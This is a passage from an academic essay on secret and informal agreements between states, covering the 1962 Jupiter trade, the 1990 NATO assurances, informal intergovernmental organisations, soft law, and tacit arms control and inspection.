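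Secrecy removes a penalty for breaking a promise, but the fear of exposure can partly replace it. Keren Yarhi-Milo argues in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013) that a leader who secretly makes a controversial concession becomes vulnerable, because the other side can reveal it. Suppose Kennedy would have gained 2 by keeping the Jupiter missiles in Turkey but lost 10 if the Soviet government had convinced the world that he had secretly traded them. He would then keep his promise to remove them if breaking it raised the chance of exposure by more than 20 percentage points.

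The threat would not work if Moscow were equally likely to reveal the trade whatever Kennedy did. It would also be weaker without documents. If people would believe an undocumented Soviet claim only half the time, Kennedy's expected loss would fall to 5 and the threshold would rise to 40 points. Robert Kennedy therefore protected his brother by returning Khrushchev's letter, but he also made the promise harder to enforce.

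Until April 1963 the Soviet government had its own reason to keep quiet, since disclosure would have stopped the removal of the Jupiters. After that it could have spoken, but Khrushchev still did not. Perhaps he valued the confidential channel with Kennedy or doubted that anyone would believe him.

Khrushchev's risk was also fairly small. Removing a few missiles was a single act with a rough deadline, and Soviet intelligence could see whether it had happened. In his memoirs he called the American concession "symbolic" because the missiles were already obsolete. The historian Philip Nash nevertheless regards the trade as the first agreement of the nuclear arms race under which both sides dismantled working delivery systems. The trade is strong evidence that rivals can carry out a secret exchange, but much weaker evidence that they would secretly give up weapons they still valued.

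### Whether concealment can signal restraint

Some theorists argue that secrecy helps rivals show restraint. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson studied governments that covertly intervene in foreign wars. Such a government often cannot hide its role from its main rival but can hide it from the public. If the rival also keeps quiet, neither leader has to face public demands to escalate, and each can infer that the other wants to limit the war. During the Korean War, for example, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and Washington knew but did not publicise it.

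The Cuban crisis supports Carson's claim only for cases in which the rival knows what the other side is concealing. The Soviet Union had shipped its missiles to Cuba in secret while assuring the Americans that it would not send any. The Americans saw this as deception, and Robert Kennedy was still complaining about it when he returned the letter.

Khrushchev's public silence about Turkey had the opposite effect, because Kennedy knew what Khrushchev was leaving out. Khrushchev had demanded the trade in a broadcast a day earlier. By omitting it from his acceptance, he gave up the chance to show he had won something and let much of the world think he had simply backed down. A leader who mainly wanted to humiliate Kennedy would not have done this.

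Kennedy's own secrecy revealed much less about his intentions, because he would have wanted a hidden, undocumented promise whether he meant to keep it or break it. Silence is a good signal of sincerity only if an insincere leader would have too much to lose by staying silent.

Carson's theory is also mainly about wars in progress, where each side can watch what the other does, rather than promises of future conduct. Theories of secret cooperation are also hard to test, because historians can study only the bargains that somebody eventually revealed.

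### The 1990 assurances about NATO

After the fall of the Berlin Wall, the United States wanted a united Germany to belong to NATO, which required Soviet consent. On 9 February 1990, Secretary of State James Baker assured the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that NATO's "jurisdiction" would not extend "one inch to the east", as quoted in War on the Rocks. The same day, Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, described to the head of the KGB a proposal that NATO troops would not move any further east. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, gave Gorbachev a similar assurance the next day.

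The negotiators of German unification in 1990 did not put a promise about Eastern Europe into an agreed text. In May, Gorbachev conceded that the Germans could choose their own alliance. The treaty on unification, signed in September, kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany but set no limit on NATO's membership. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999, and Russian leaders have accused it of breaking its word ever since.

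In *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009), Mark Kramer rejected the accusation. On his reading of the records, the negotiators discussed NATO's position in East Germany but never the membership of other countries. Mary Sarotte argued in 2010 that the Soviet Union could briefly have struck a deal with the United States, but that Gorbachev heard an offer and did not secure it.

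Joshua Shifrinson, in *Deal or No Deal?* (2016), thinks this standard is too strict for diplomacy. States often bargain through spoken assurances, so he counts the repeated American statements as a pledge that the Soviet Union received in exchange for accepting German unification. He also believes the United States was insincere, because it kept the possibility of expansion open and was trying to increase its power in Europe. He concedes that there is no evidence that the United States was actively planning in 1990 to expand NATO into Eastern Europe.

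Svetlana Savranskaya and Tom Blanton published American, Soviet and European records in *NATO Expansion* (2017) and described "a cascade of assurances" to Gorbachev and other Soviet leaders in 1990 and 1991. They concluded that the talks covered more than East Germany. The papers of Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, also indicate that he was thinking about NATO's role in Eastern Europe at the time, which poses a problem for Kramer's argument.

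The historian Timothy Sayle finds Shifrinson's argument reasonable but doubts that the Americans meant more than the location of troops within Germany. In *Article Review 63* (2016), he cites a 2014 interview in which Gorbachev said that nobody had discussed NATO expansion at all. Gorbachev also said in that interview that the expansion violated the spirit of what he had heard in 1990. On another occasion, he said that Baker and others had assured him NATO would not move "one centimetre to the east". *“Breach of Promise” by the West* (2018), a paper from Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy, quotes that statement but accepts his denial as true.

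The records make it hard to deny that Western leaders gave assurances, and most of the remaining dispute is about what those assurances covered and how long they lasted. Kramer's side has the better case if an assurance given early in a negotiation lapses when the final treaty omits it, and Shifrinson's does if the assurance remains in force until somebody withdraws it. Duncan Hollis proposes in *Delimiting “Agreements” for International Law* (2024) that an agreement requires mutuality and commitment, including some shared expectations. Baker and Gorbachev probably shared no expectation about Poland, which still belonged to the Warsaw Pact.

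In his *Correspondence* (2017) with Shifrinson, Richard Maass accepts that the Americans made an offer, but points out that this does not establish whether the expansion caused later conflicts with Russia or whether it was wrong.

### Why unwritten assurances fail

The 1990 assurances had no agreed text to settle what "east" meant. Even Baker's word "jurisdiction" was unclear because, as Sayle observes, NATO has no jurisdiction in any meaningful sense. Each government had its own notes, which stayed classified for years while politicians argued about them.

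The Soviet and American leaders who took part in the 1990 talks also soon lost power. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, and President George H. W. Bush left office in January 1993. Bill Clinton had promised Russia nothing in 1990, and neither had the Eastern European governments that later applied to join NATO. New leaders can read what a treaty requires, but they may not know about a conversation their predecessors had.

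Participants and their successors tend to remember the version that suits them, often sincerely. Russian leaders emphasise what Baker said in February, while American officials emphasise the September treaty. By contrast, the United States completed the Jupiter trade while both leaders who made it were still in office, so the deal did not have to survive a change of government or a long argument over its meaning.

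A written text would have prevented some of this, but the parties might still have broken it. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed security assurances for Ukraine, which was giving up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia violated the memorandum in 2014, according to the National Security Archive's account of the Budapest summit. Because the assurances were in writing, other governments could at least point to the ones Russia had broken.

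### When two accounts are better than one

Governments sometimes deliberately leave an understanding open to two readings. For example, after Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin on 30 October 1962, Dobrynin told Moscow that Kennedy had confirmed an understanding on Turkey. But Kennedy wrote in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962) that he had ruled out "any kind of a deal", and that Dobrynin had said he understood there was no arrangement.

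The disagreement did no harm because both men also reported that the United States expected to resolve the matter within months. The Americans would remove the same missiles at about the same time whether they called this a promise or a coincidence, so each government could keep its own account.

The public half of the settlement was ambiguous too. Kennedy had made his pledge not to invade Cuba conditional on UN supervision, which Fidel Castro refused to allow. In December 1962 Khrushchev asked Kennedy to put the pledge in documents registered with the UN. He noted that everyone could see the Soviet missiles had gone, whereas the American commitment had to outlast Kennedy's presidency. Kennedy replied that he also needed assurances about Cuba's behavior, and left the details to their representatives. The two governments never agreed on a text.

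The ambiguity of the 1962 understanding caused trouble in 1970, when the Soviet Union started building what looked like a submarine base at the Cuban port of Cienfuegos. President Nixon asked for the understanding's exact wording. His staff told him, in a memorandum that the State Department has since published, that it was implicit and "never formally buttoned down". Dobrynin said that Soviet submarines might visit Cuban ports but not "in an operational capacity". Kissinger gave Dobrynin a note to clarify the understanding because he worried about what counted as a "base", as he explained in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Nixon*. The two governments settled the dispute privately, and the United States still did not invade Cuba.

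The United States and China have long used ambiguity over Taiwan. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the American side "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait regard Taiwan as part of China, and does not challenge that view. The Chinese text of the 1979 joint communiqué renders "acknowledge" with a word closer to "recognise", which lets Beijing claim a larger concession than Washington says it made. The ambiguity has helped the two governments maintain relations, but it would be of little use if either tried to settle Taiwan's status. The two governments also give different public accounts of what they have agreed on AI.

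Ambiguity worked less well in the Basic Principles that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1972 to define how the superpowers should behave towards each other. Lipson calls the text vague and says it wrongly seemed to show that the United States accepted Soviet views on competition in other regions. Alexander George called such elements "a pseudoagreement". Both countries kept competing in Africa and the Middle East, where their readings of the text called for different conduct, so they soon accused each other of breaking the rules.

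Two accounts of an agreement can coexist as long as both sides would act the same way under either. But events may eventually force a choice between them. If there is a 10 percent chance of this each year, the ambiguity has a 59 percent chance of lasting five years but only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten. That may be enough if the parties expect the issue to become less important, or if they use the time to negotiate a clearer rule.

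Negotiators can also decide in advance who will interpret an unclear word. The 1990 treaty on Germany barred foreign forces from being "deployed" in the former East Germany, but the parties disagreed about whether this ruled out brief crossings and exercises. They added a written minute that left the meaning to the German government, which had to take every party's security interests into account.

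## Power and disputes over the form itself

Lipson, Guzman and other rationalists mostly explain an agreement's form by its efficiency. In their account, two governments choose an informal agreement because it suits their shared problem and benefits both, for example through speed or a smaller loss if one breaks its promise. In the rival power account, governments often want different forms, and the stronger one tends to get its way.

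Efficiency does not always determine which form states choose, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose formality runs from 0, for an oral understanding, to 10, for a treaty with a court. State A prefers a 2 and state B an 8. Each gains 10 from an agreement in its preferred form, and 1 less for each point the actual form is from that preference.

| Form | A's gain | B's gain | Combined gain |
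|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The combined gain is 14 at every point from 2 to 8, so two states that cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer one of these forms to another. When states care about their own gains, bargaining power can determine which form they choose. If A could gain 9 by working with other partners, it would refuse any form above 3. B would then accept 3, because a gain of 5 is better than no agreement.

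### The growth of informal organisations

Scholars have tested these accounts mostly on intergovernmental organisations, which leave more records than single understandings do. In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) define an informal intergovernmental organisation as a group of at least three states whose senior representatives meet repeatedly and openly share certain expectations, but which has no treaty or permanent secretariat. Examples include the G20 and the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose 35 members follow a common export policy for a detailed list of missile equipment, though they are not legally required to.

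Vabulas and Snidal found 149 such organisations, starting with the Concert of Europe in 1815. The table shows their status in 2017.

| Fate by 2017 | Number |
|---|---|
| Still without a treaty or secretariat | 94 |
| Gained a permanent secretariat | 21 |
| Gained a treaty | 4 |
| Gained both | 11 |
| Ended without a replacement | 19 |

Only 13 percent of the informal organisations had ended. Vabulas and Snidal cite Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count of 528 formal organisations that states created between 1815 and 2015, of which 178, or 34 percent, had ended. The difference is partly because most informal organisations are younger and have had less time to fail. Still, one might have expected more of them to disappear, since members can abandon them easily and they have no staff with jobs to defend.

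Informal organisations began to multiply in the 1980s and are still multiplying, while the number of formal ones levelled off in the 1990s. Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker (2021) also date the turn to informal institutions to the 1980s and think it accelerated in the 1990s.

The number of informal organisations depends on how they are defined. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, counts any organisation that states founded with a nonbinding text, even if it has a small secretariat. He therefore includes the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, whose terms of reference state that its authority "does not derive from an international treaty". Vabulas and Snidal leave it out because it has a secretariat. On Roger's definition, the number of informal organisations rose from 31 in 1975 to 179 in 2005, when they made up roughly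 a third of the total. *The new terrain of global governance* introduces a later dataset in which their share is also one-third.

The definition of informal organisations affects whether they appear smaller than formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal report an average of 24 members for informal organisations and 37 for formal ones, whereas *The new terrain of global governance* finds the two kinds similar in size.

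Vabulas and Snidal classify 32 percent of informal organisations as mainly concerned with security, compared with 4 percent of formal ones. They think this is because states are most protective of their freedom of action in security and most anxious to keep discussions confidential. This is an efficiency explanation, since every member gets the autonomy it wants.

### Who wants which form

Roger thinks efficiency explains only part of the trend. He points out that regional organisations working on the same subject, such as money laundering or banking, often differ in formality, which would be surprising if the problem determined the form. His theory begins with the officials who negotiate for each state.

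Elected politicians and the departments they run tend to prefer treaties. A minister gains prestige at home by signing one, and a treaty makes it harder for the next government to reverse the policy. Independent agencies, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, tend to prefer informal arrangements because these give legislators, lawyers and diplomats fewer chances to interfere.

Politicians and agencies may each have to give up their first choice. Politicians may settle for an informal agreement when many opponents can block a treaty. Agencies may have to accept a more formal approach if politicians join the negotiations. For example, American and European competition regulators long preferred to cooperate informally. When trade officials became involved, those officials were much more willing to take competition policy to the World Trade Organization, although developing countries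 soon defeated the idea.

Once each government has decided what it wants, the governments bargain. Power matters little if they agree, as when the central banks and regulators that set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision all wanted to keep their independence. If they disagree, Roger expects the result to favour the state that can most easily accept the status quo, or that can make refusal unattractive to the others.

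His main example is the International Trade Organization, which governments planned in the 1940s. Interest groups and members of Congress opposed it, so American officials built up the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) instead. European governments may have preferred a more formal organisation, but they went along because they could not run a world trading system without the United States.

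The GATT example is more about the form of an organisation than about whether commitments are legally binding. GATT had no founding charter as an organisation, but its trade rules were binding under international law. The United States did not ask its partners to make only a political commitment on tariffs.

### How well the theory does

Roger tested the theory on 90 organisations created between 1950 and 2005 by and among 25 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. He collected lists of the delegates who negotiated each one, and scored delegates from independent agencies +1 and all others −1. He then averaged the scores within each country and weighted the countries by the size of their economies, as a rough measure of bargaining power.

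Suppose a country with 60 percent of the group's combined economy sends three central bankers and one diplomat and scores 0.5. A second country, with 30 percent, sends one central banker and three diplomats and scores −0.5. A third, with 10 percent, sends only diplomats and scores −1. The weighted total is 0.05, slightly on the side of the independent agencies. If all three countries counted equally, the average would be −0.33.

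Roger measured domestic constraints with an index of how many political actors could block a policy, again weighting each country by the size of its economy. He also coded the features that are important in efficiency theories. The table shows the change in the probability that an organisation was informal when each factor rose by one standard deviation, which is a fairly ordinary difference between cases.

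| Factor | Efficiency theories expect | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Independent officials in the lead | No clear effect | +20 points |
| Domestic constraints | No clear effect | +13 points |
| Temptation to cheat | Less informality | −15 points |
| Need for confidentiality | More informality | −9 points |
| Uncertainty about the future | More informality | Not significant |
| Need for speed | More informality | Not significant |

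As efficiency theories predict, states seem to want more formal organisations when members might gain by breaking the rules. But uncertainty and urgency, two standard explanations for informality, had no detectable effect.

Confidentiality had the opposite effect to what these theories predict. Roger coded every organisation dealing with security or money as needing secrecy, and the founders in his sample were all OECD members. Vabulas and Snidal looked at organisations around the world but compared percentages without controlling for other differences. The two studies therefore leave it unclear whether a need for secrecy leads governments to choose informal organisations.

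The result for independent officials might also be misleading. Politicians may let agencies take the lead only when nobody is tempted to cheat, and the lack of temptation may be the real reason the organisation is informal. Roger therefore compared organisations with similar temptations to cheat, secrecy needs and domestic constraints. Independent leadership still raised the probability of informality by 27 to 35 percentage points, depending on the method. The highest estimate has a margin of error of about 40 points either way, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

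Roger's evidence is stronger on domestic politics than on bargaining between states. He never directly measures whether governments disagreed about the form. His main model accounts for power only by giving larger economies more weight, and he does not show that this weighting predicts the outcome better than counting every country equally. He also tests whether informality was more likely when the United States, Britain or France took part, and finds no significant effect. This result gives no support to the idea that great powers generally push for informality, but it doesn't refute his theory, because a powerful state may want a treaty.

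### Treaties that leave punishment unwritten

States can also disagree about one part of a treaty and leave that part informal. The published version of *What's left out and why?* (2013) applies Koremenos's method to punishment provisions in 234 treaties and other registered agreements. Only 77 of them, about a third, specify how the parties may punish a violation. The share is 46 percent for economic agreements and 17 percent for security agreements.

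In her statistical model, a strong temptation to cheat raised the probability of such a provision by 29 percentage points on average. The probability was 43 points higher if domestic politics might later lead a government to break its word, and 20 points lower if the agreement had only two parties, which can punish each other without coordinating. The model correctly classified 85 percent of the agreements.

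Koremenos then examined the 13 agreements that the model had "misclassified" by giving them at least a 50 percent chance of having a punishment provision when they had none. They include the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (84 percent) and a collective security treaty (90 percent).

A missing provision does not prove that the parties meant to punish violations informally. Even if a model's probabilities are accurate, 16 percent of the agreements with an 84 percent predicted chance of including the provision should lack it. Governments may also have signed without caring whether anyone complied. Koremenos reports that she had so far found some form of enforcement in five of the 13 cases and clear failure in one.

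She compared the 13 misclassified agreements, which lacked the punishment provisions the model predicted, with agreements that had them as predicted. The 13 had more varied members. On a democracy scale from −10 to 10, the two most different parties to each agreement were about 19 points apart on average, compared with 12 for the others. Larger differences in military strength also made unwritten punishment more likely, while larger differences in wealth seemed to make it less likely.

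The findings about power rest on only 28 agreements, because data were missing for the rest. In an earlier draft of *What's left out and why?*, Koremenos used a somewhat different comparison and found no significant effect of either power differences or American participation. The United States had joined 7 of the 14 agreements misclassified in that draft and 151 of the other 220, which, if anything, suggests that it favours written provisions.

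The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was not in her sample, shows how unwritten punishment works. The treaty has no punishment clause, but the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. Syria escaped sanctions because Russia and China supported it. When West Germany secretly agreed in 1975 to help Brazil build nuclear plants, American officials considered applying strong pressure, but Kissinger objected to treating a close ally that way.

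Koremenos argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty itself makes a difference, because India and Israel never joined it and received milder treatment when they acquired nuclear weapons. The contrast is less sharp than she suggests, since the United States imposed sanctions on India after its nuclear tests in 1998. But the examples show that when punishment is unwritten, powerful states decide who is punished, and can punish an opponent and spare a friend without breaking any rule.

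### Using soft law against hard law

Abbott and Snidal describe soft law as a way for states to compromise, and many scholars see it as preparation for a treaty. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, argue that states also use soft law to undermine existing law. They expect this mainly when powerful states disagree about who should gain from a rule. A government that dislikes a treaty but cannot change it may promote a different standard elsewhere and then cite that standard when interpreting the treaty.

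The main case is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998. A binding World Trade Organization agreement requires governments to base food restrictions on scientific evidence of risk, a requirement that favoured American exporters. Under the same agreement, a restriction is presumed lawful if it conforms to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body whose food standards are not binding in themselves.

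The EU therefore had a reason to change the nonbinding standards. It pressed Codex to accept precaution and nonscientific concerns as grounds for restricting food, while the United States resisted. It also supported the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty that gives governments more freedom to refuse imports of living modified organisms when the evidence is uncertain.

The strategy had limited success in court. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 the panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. The panel did not consider itself bound to take the Cartagena Protocol into account, because the three countries were not parties to it.

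The dispute also made Codex less useful for technical discussion. Governments argued there about labels for genetically modified food for almost two decades and adopted a compromise text only in 2011. When a nonbinding standard can decide a legal case, negotiators fight over its words as they would over a treaty's, and soft law loses much of its flexibility. Shaffer and Pollack call this "hardening". A treaty can likewise become "softer" when competing standards make its requirements less certain.

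### Telling power from efficiency

Supporters of the power account disagree about which form powerful states prefer. Koremenos cites Randall Stone, who argues that formal rules generally protect weak states, while informal practices serve strong ones. Shaffer and Pollack expect a state to choose hard law when it knows what it wants and has the strength or support to get it, and to settle for soft law otherwise. In Roger's theory, a powerful state's preference depends on who governs and negotiates at home. An informal agreement between unequal states is therefore not evidence by itself that the stronger state imposed its preferred form.

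Efficiency and power can also explain the same outcome. Leaving punishment out of the written agreement lets states fit their response to each violation, which may benefit every party, but it also lets strong states favour their allies. Koremenos concludes that both efficiency and power influence what states leave out of their agreements.

The accounts are even harder to separate when states trade form for substance. In the example with two states, B might accept an informal agreement at 2 instead of a compromise at 5 if A gave it a concession worth 3 on another matter. The agreement would satisfy both states even though they had wanted different forms. A researcher who saw only the text would miss the disagreement and the concession that resolved it.

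Negotiating records are the best evidence of disputes over form, because they show which form each government proposed and what it gave up. Cases where the problem stayed the same while power or domestic politics changed are also useful. For example, when Congress resisted the International Trade Organization, the need for trade rules remained, but the United States changed the form it was willing to accept.

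Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, points out that the efficiency account also does not explain how informal arrangements deal with cheating, the problem that formal rules traditionally solve. The usual answer is that the members think alike, which may be true of central bankers but is hardly true of rivals.

The research gives good reason to doubt that the form of an agreement depends only on the problem it addresses. There is weaker evidence that the stronger state gets the form it prefers when governments disagree, because little of the data covers such disagreements.

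### From organisations to single agreements

Even good evidence about organisations applies only partly to a single promise between two states. Vabulas and Snidal require at least three members and recurring meetings, which excludes bilateral understandings. Roger assumes that governments have already decided to create an organisation. He also doubts that his theory works the same way in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints and agencies are often independent only in name.

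The long life of informal organisations also does little to show that informal promises last. An organisation survives if its members keep meeting, even if they break their promises. A promise to limit a weapon fails as soon as one side exceeds the limit, even if the leaders keep holding summits.

The organisations show that governments repeatedly choose nonbinding forms for security matters, and don't always regard these forms as a stopgap until they can agree on a treaty. Informal organisations that gain both a treaty and a secretariat take more than 20 years on average to do so. Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organisation that later became informal.

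Individual cases are more useful for understanding disputes over form between two rivals. In December 1962 Khrushchev failed to get a registered text of the American pledge not to invade Cuba. This fits the power account, because he had already withdrawn his missiles and had little left to offer. In 2002 Putin obtained the binding treaty he wanted on nuclear cuts, although Russia was much the weaker state. The Senate also wanted a treaty, and Bush had already announced the cuts, so Bush gave up little by agreeing. A weaker state may get the form it wants if the stronger one does not care enough to refuse.

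## How rivals have limited arms without a treaty

Rival states have sometimes limited their weapons without negotiating a written agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without signing anything, and in 1991 their presidents announced in separate speeches that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. These cases show how far two hostile governments can get without a treaty, which helps to identify what a treaty adds.

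### How restraint starts

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) suggested that governments might control arms less by negotiating in Geneva than by acting and waiting for a response. One government visibly holds back and tells or hints to its rival what matching step it would accept. If the rival takes that step, both keep watching and continue their restraint only as long as the other does.

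In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed a way to cut nuclear arms without a treaty, which George Downs and David Rocke quote in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011; first published 1987). The United States would temporarily halve its nuclear forces by sending half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth on half its Minuteman missile silos and mothballing half its strategic bombers. It would then invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and make the cuts permanent if it did. Soviet satellites could have seen the earth on the silos, and the United States could have dug out its missiles if the Soviet Union did not follow.

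As in the repeated game, neither side has to trust the other. Schelling thought that signed arms agreements were also enforced mainly by each side's fear of ending the other's restraint. He therefore doubted that a written document could do much to strengthen the superpowers' tacit understanding, which both officially denied, that neither would use nuclear weapons in a limited war.

Schelling's definition of arms control included anything that each side avoided because it expected the other to avoid it too, and he found a good deal of it in 1960. American and Soviet bombers on patrol seemed to stay behind lines that the other side could recognise. Neither country jammed the other's military communications. But most of these limits concerned what the two countries did with their weapons rather than how many they owned.

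### Why unwritten limits have to be simple

If two governments do not discuss a limit, each has to recognize it in the other's behavior. Schelling argued that the limit must therefore rest on an obvious distinction, like the one between land and water, or between giving an ally weapons and sending it soldiers. A complete halt to nuclear tests meets this standard. If each side chose which explosive yields, altitudes and places to rule out, they would probably choose differently and then disagree about whether their restraints were equivalent.

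A simple limit may favour one side. Schelling thought governments might accept the bias more readily when the limit came from the nature of the problem and neither of them had designed it. He also pointed out that negotiators can balance one bias against another by combining several measures. Suppose a ban on one kind of missile is worth 1 to the United States and 5 to Russia, and a ban on one kind of bomber is worth 5 to the United States and 1 to Russia. Either ban alone benefits one country much more than the other, but both together give each country 6. Negotiators can write that exchange into a treaty, but two governments that communicate mainly through their actions would struggle even to propose it.

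Treaties can also contain rules that neither side would discover by watching the other. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Russia could not have inferred this rule from the movements of American bombers.

An unwritten limit also requires the rival to understand the reason for it. The parties to a treaty can carry out clear terms even if they misjudge each other's motives. Schelling gave the hypothetical example of the United States building more missile submarines because they could survive a surprise attack and so did not have to fire quickly, and hoping the Soviet Union would do the same. Unless the Soviet government understood this reasoning, it might see only that its enemy was building more submarines.

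### When each side misreads the other

In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, first published in 1985, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (2011) compared three ways to slow an arms race: unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. They considered races in which governments have poor intelligence, deceive each other, misinterpret what they see or lack full control over their own forces. Downs and Rocke then used simulations in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* to study what happens when one state makes a cooperative gesture without knowing how its rival will respond.

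Suppose two states have each been adding 100 missiles a year, and one of them adds only 60. A rival that wants to keep building regardless will add 100 again, while one that reciprocates will add 60. Downs and Rocke also modelled a cautious rival, which answers a cut with a smaller one. It would add 80, halfway between the other state's 60 and its own previous 100. Before making the cut, the first state must estimate how likely it is to face each kind of rival, because it will fall 40 missiles behind if the rival adds 100.

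Biased perception can defeat tacit bargaining even when both states want to reciprocate. Downs and Rocke drew on psychological research into how people judge their own and others' conduct, and built a bias into their simulation. They thought a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible. Suppose each state overestimates the other's increase by 10 percent and matches the increase it perceives. After the first state adds 60, its rival adds 66, the first state then adds about 73, and so on. By the sixth response, a state is adding 106, more than before the gesture, although each state believes it has only kept pace.

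A government can allow for such mistakes by waiting for more evidence before it responds, but the delay also helps a rival that is cheating. The table illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers. It assumes that a government's intelligence service raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when the rival complies and detects cheating in 80 percent of the years when the rival cheats.

| The government ends its restraint after | Chance that an honest rival sets off no response in five years | Average time before a response to a cheater |
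|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 59% | 1.25 years |
| Alarms in two consecutive years | 96% | 2.8 years |

A state following the strict rule will probably punish an honest rival within about seven years. Under the forgiving rule it rarely does, but a cheater has more than twice as long before facing a response. That delay also makes cheating more tempting. In the earlier repeated-game example, the discount factor needed for restraint rises from 0.50 to 0.71 if a cheater can count on two years without a response instead of one.

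A state can soften this trade-off by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. It might resume a small part of its programme if the evidence is doubtful, and end its restraint if the evidence is clear. But the rival has to recognise the partial response as a warning, and it may misread that too.

Parties to a treaty still have to decide which suspicions to act on. Downs and Rocke's later book, *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), treats tacit bargaining as especially relevant to keeping treaties in force. But a treaty can give the parties a place to ask questions before they retaliate. After their 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed suspicious activities privately in a Standing Consultative Commission.

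### Inspection and military secrecy

Better information would reduce false alarms and undetected cheating, and it can also slow an arms race directly. Schelling imagined two states that each feel safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. If each has 100 and both know it, neither needs to build more. But if one thinks the other might have 400, it will want at least 200. Schelling warned, though, that convincing evidence of a state's strength might reveal more about its forces than the state could tolerate.

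In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) developed a general theory of this problem. They argue that two states could usually save a great deal of money by agreeing to the balance of power that an arms race would produce anyway, yet they seldom do. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could let inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse such access because inspectors would also see things that might help the other side win a war.

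For an agreement to work, monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the state doing the monitoring would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement as an inequality, given here in simpler notation. Suppose one state can pay k for a year's work on a secret weapons programme. The programme succeeds that year with probability s, which would bring the state a gain of G. If it does not succeed, the rival detects the attempt with probability m. The agreement saves the two states V by avoiding an arms race or war, and the rival can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. With a discount factor of d, an agreement can deter cheating if

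d[s + m(1 − s)]V ≥ dsG − k.

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If d = 0.9, V = 20, G = 55, k = 2 and s = 0.2, the rival must detect at least 30 percent of unsuccessful attempts. If the programme is twice as likely to succeed in a year (s = 0.4), the rival must detect 98 percent. A weapon that a state can build quickly is therefore much harder to limit.

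How much monitoring an agreement needs also depends on how much a violation would matter. Coe and Vaynman point out that an agreement limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to none, because a few extra weapons would change the balance of power less. They also expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because ships are large and look different from civilian vessels.

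The second requirement puts an upper limit on monitoring. Suppose inspections that detect more than 60 percent of attempts would reveal so much about the state's defences that its rival would prefer to attack. The two states could then limit the slower programme with monitoring that detects between 30 and 60 percent of attempts. They could not limit the faster one, because no level of monitoring would satisfy both requirements.

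Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on negotiations from three periods.

| Subject of the talks | Could rivals see enough from outside? | Would inspections expose secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes | Inspections unnecessary | Treaties without inspections |
| Land and air forces between the world wars | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Long-range missiles, SALT I (1972) | Yes, by satellite | Inspections unnecessary | Agreement without inspections |
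| Intermediate-range missiles, INF Treaty (1987) | No | Few, after negotiators redesigned the inspections | Treaty with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | Yes | No lasting agreement |

Between the wars, Britain worried that inspectors would reveal how few military supplies it had. If France learned this, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Warships didn't raise this problem, because they took years to build and spies could see them in the dockyards.

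Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The sites it protected included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that guarded him, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, so he had good reason to fear what inspectors would learn. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

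In negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

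These cases fit the theory well, though they are too few to show how often secrecy is the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure is weak evidence of how much spending better inspections would have prevented. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that the details of verification matter only once both sides are open to an agreement.

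### When inspections require a text

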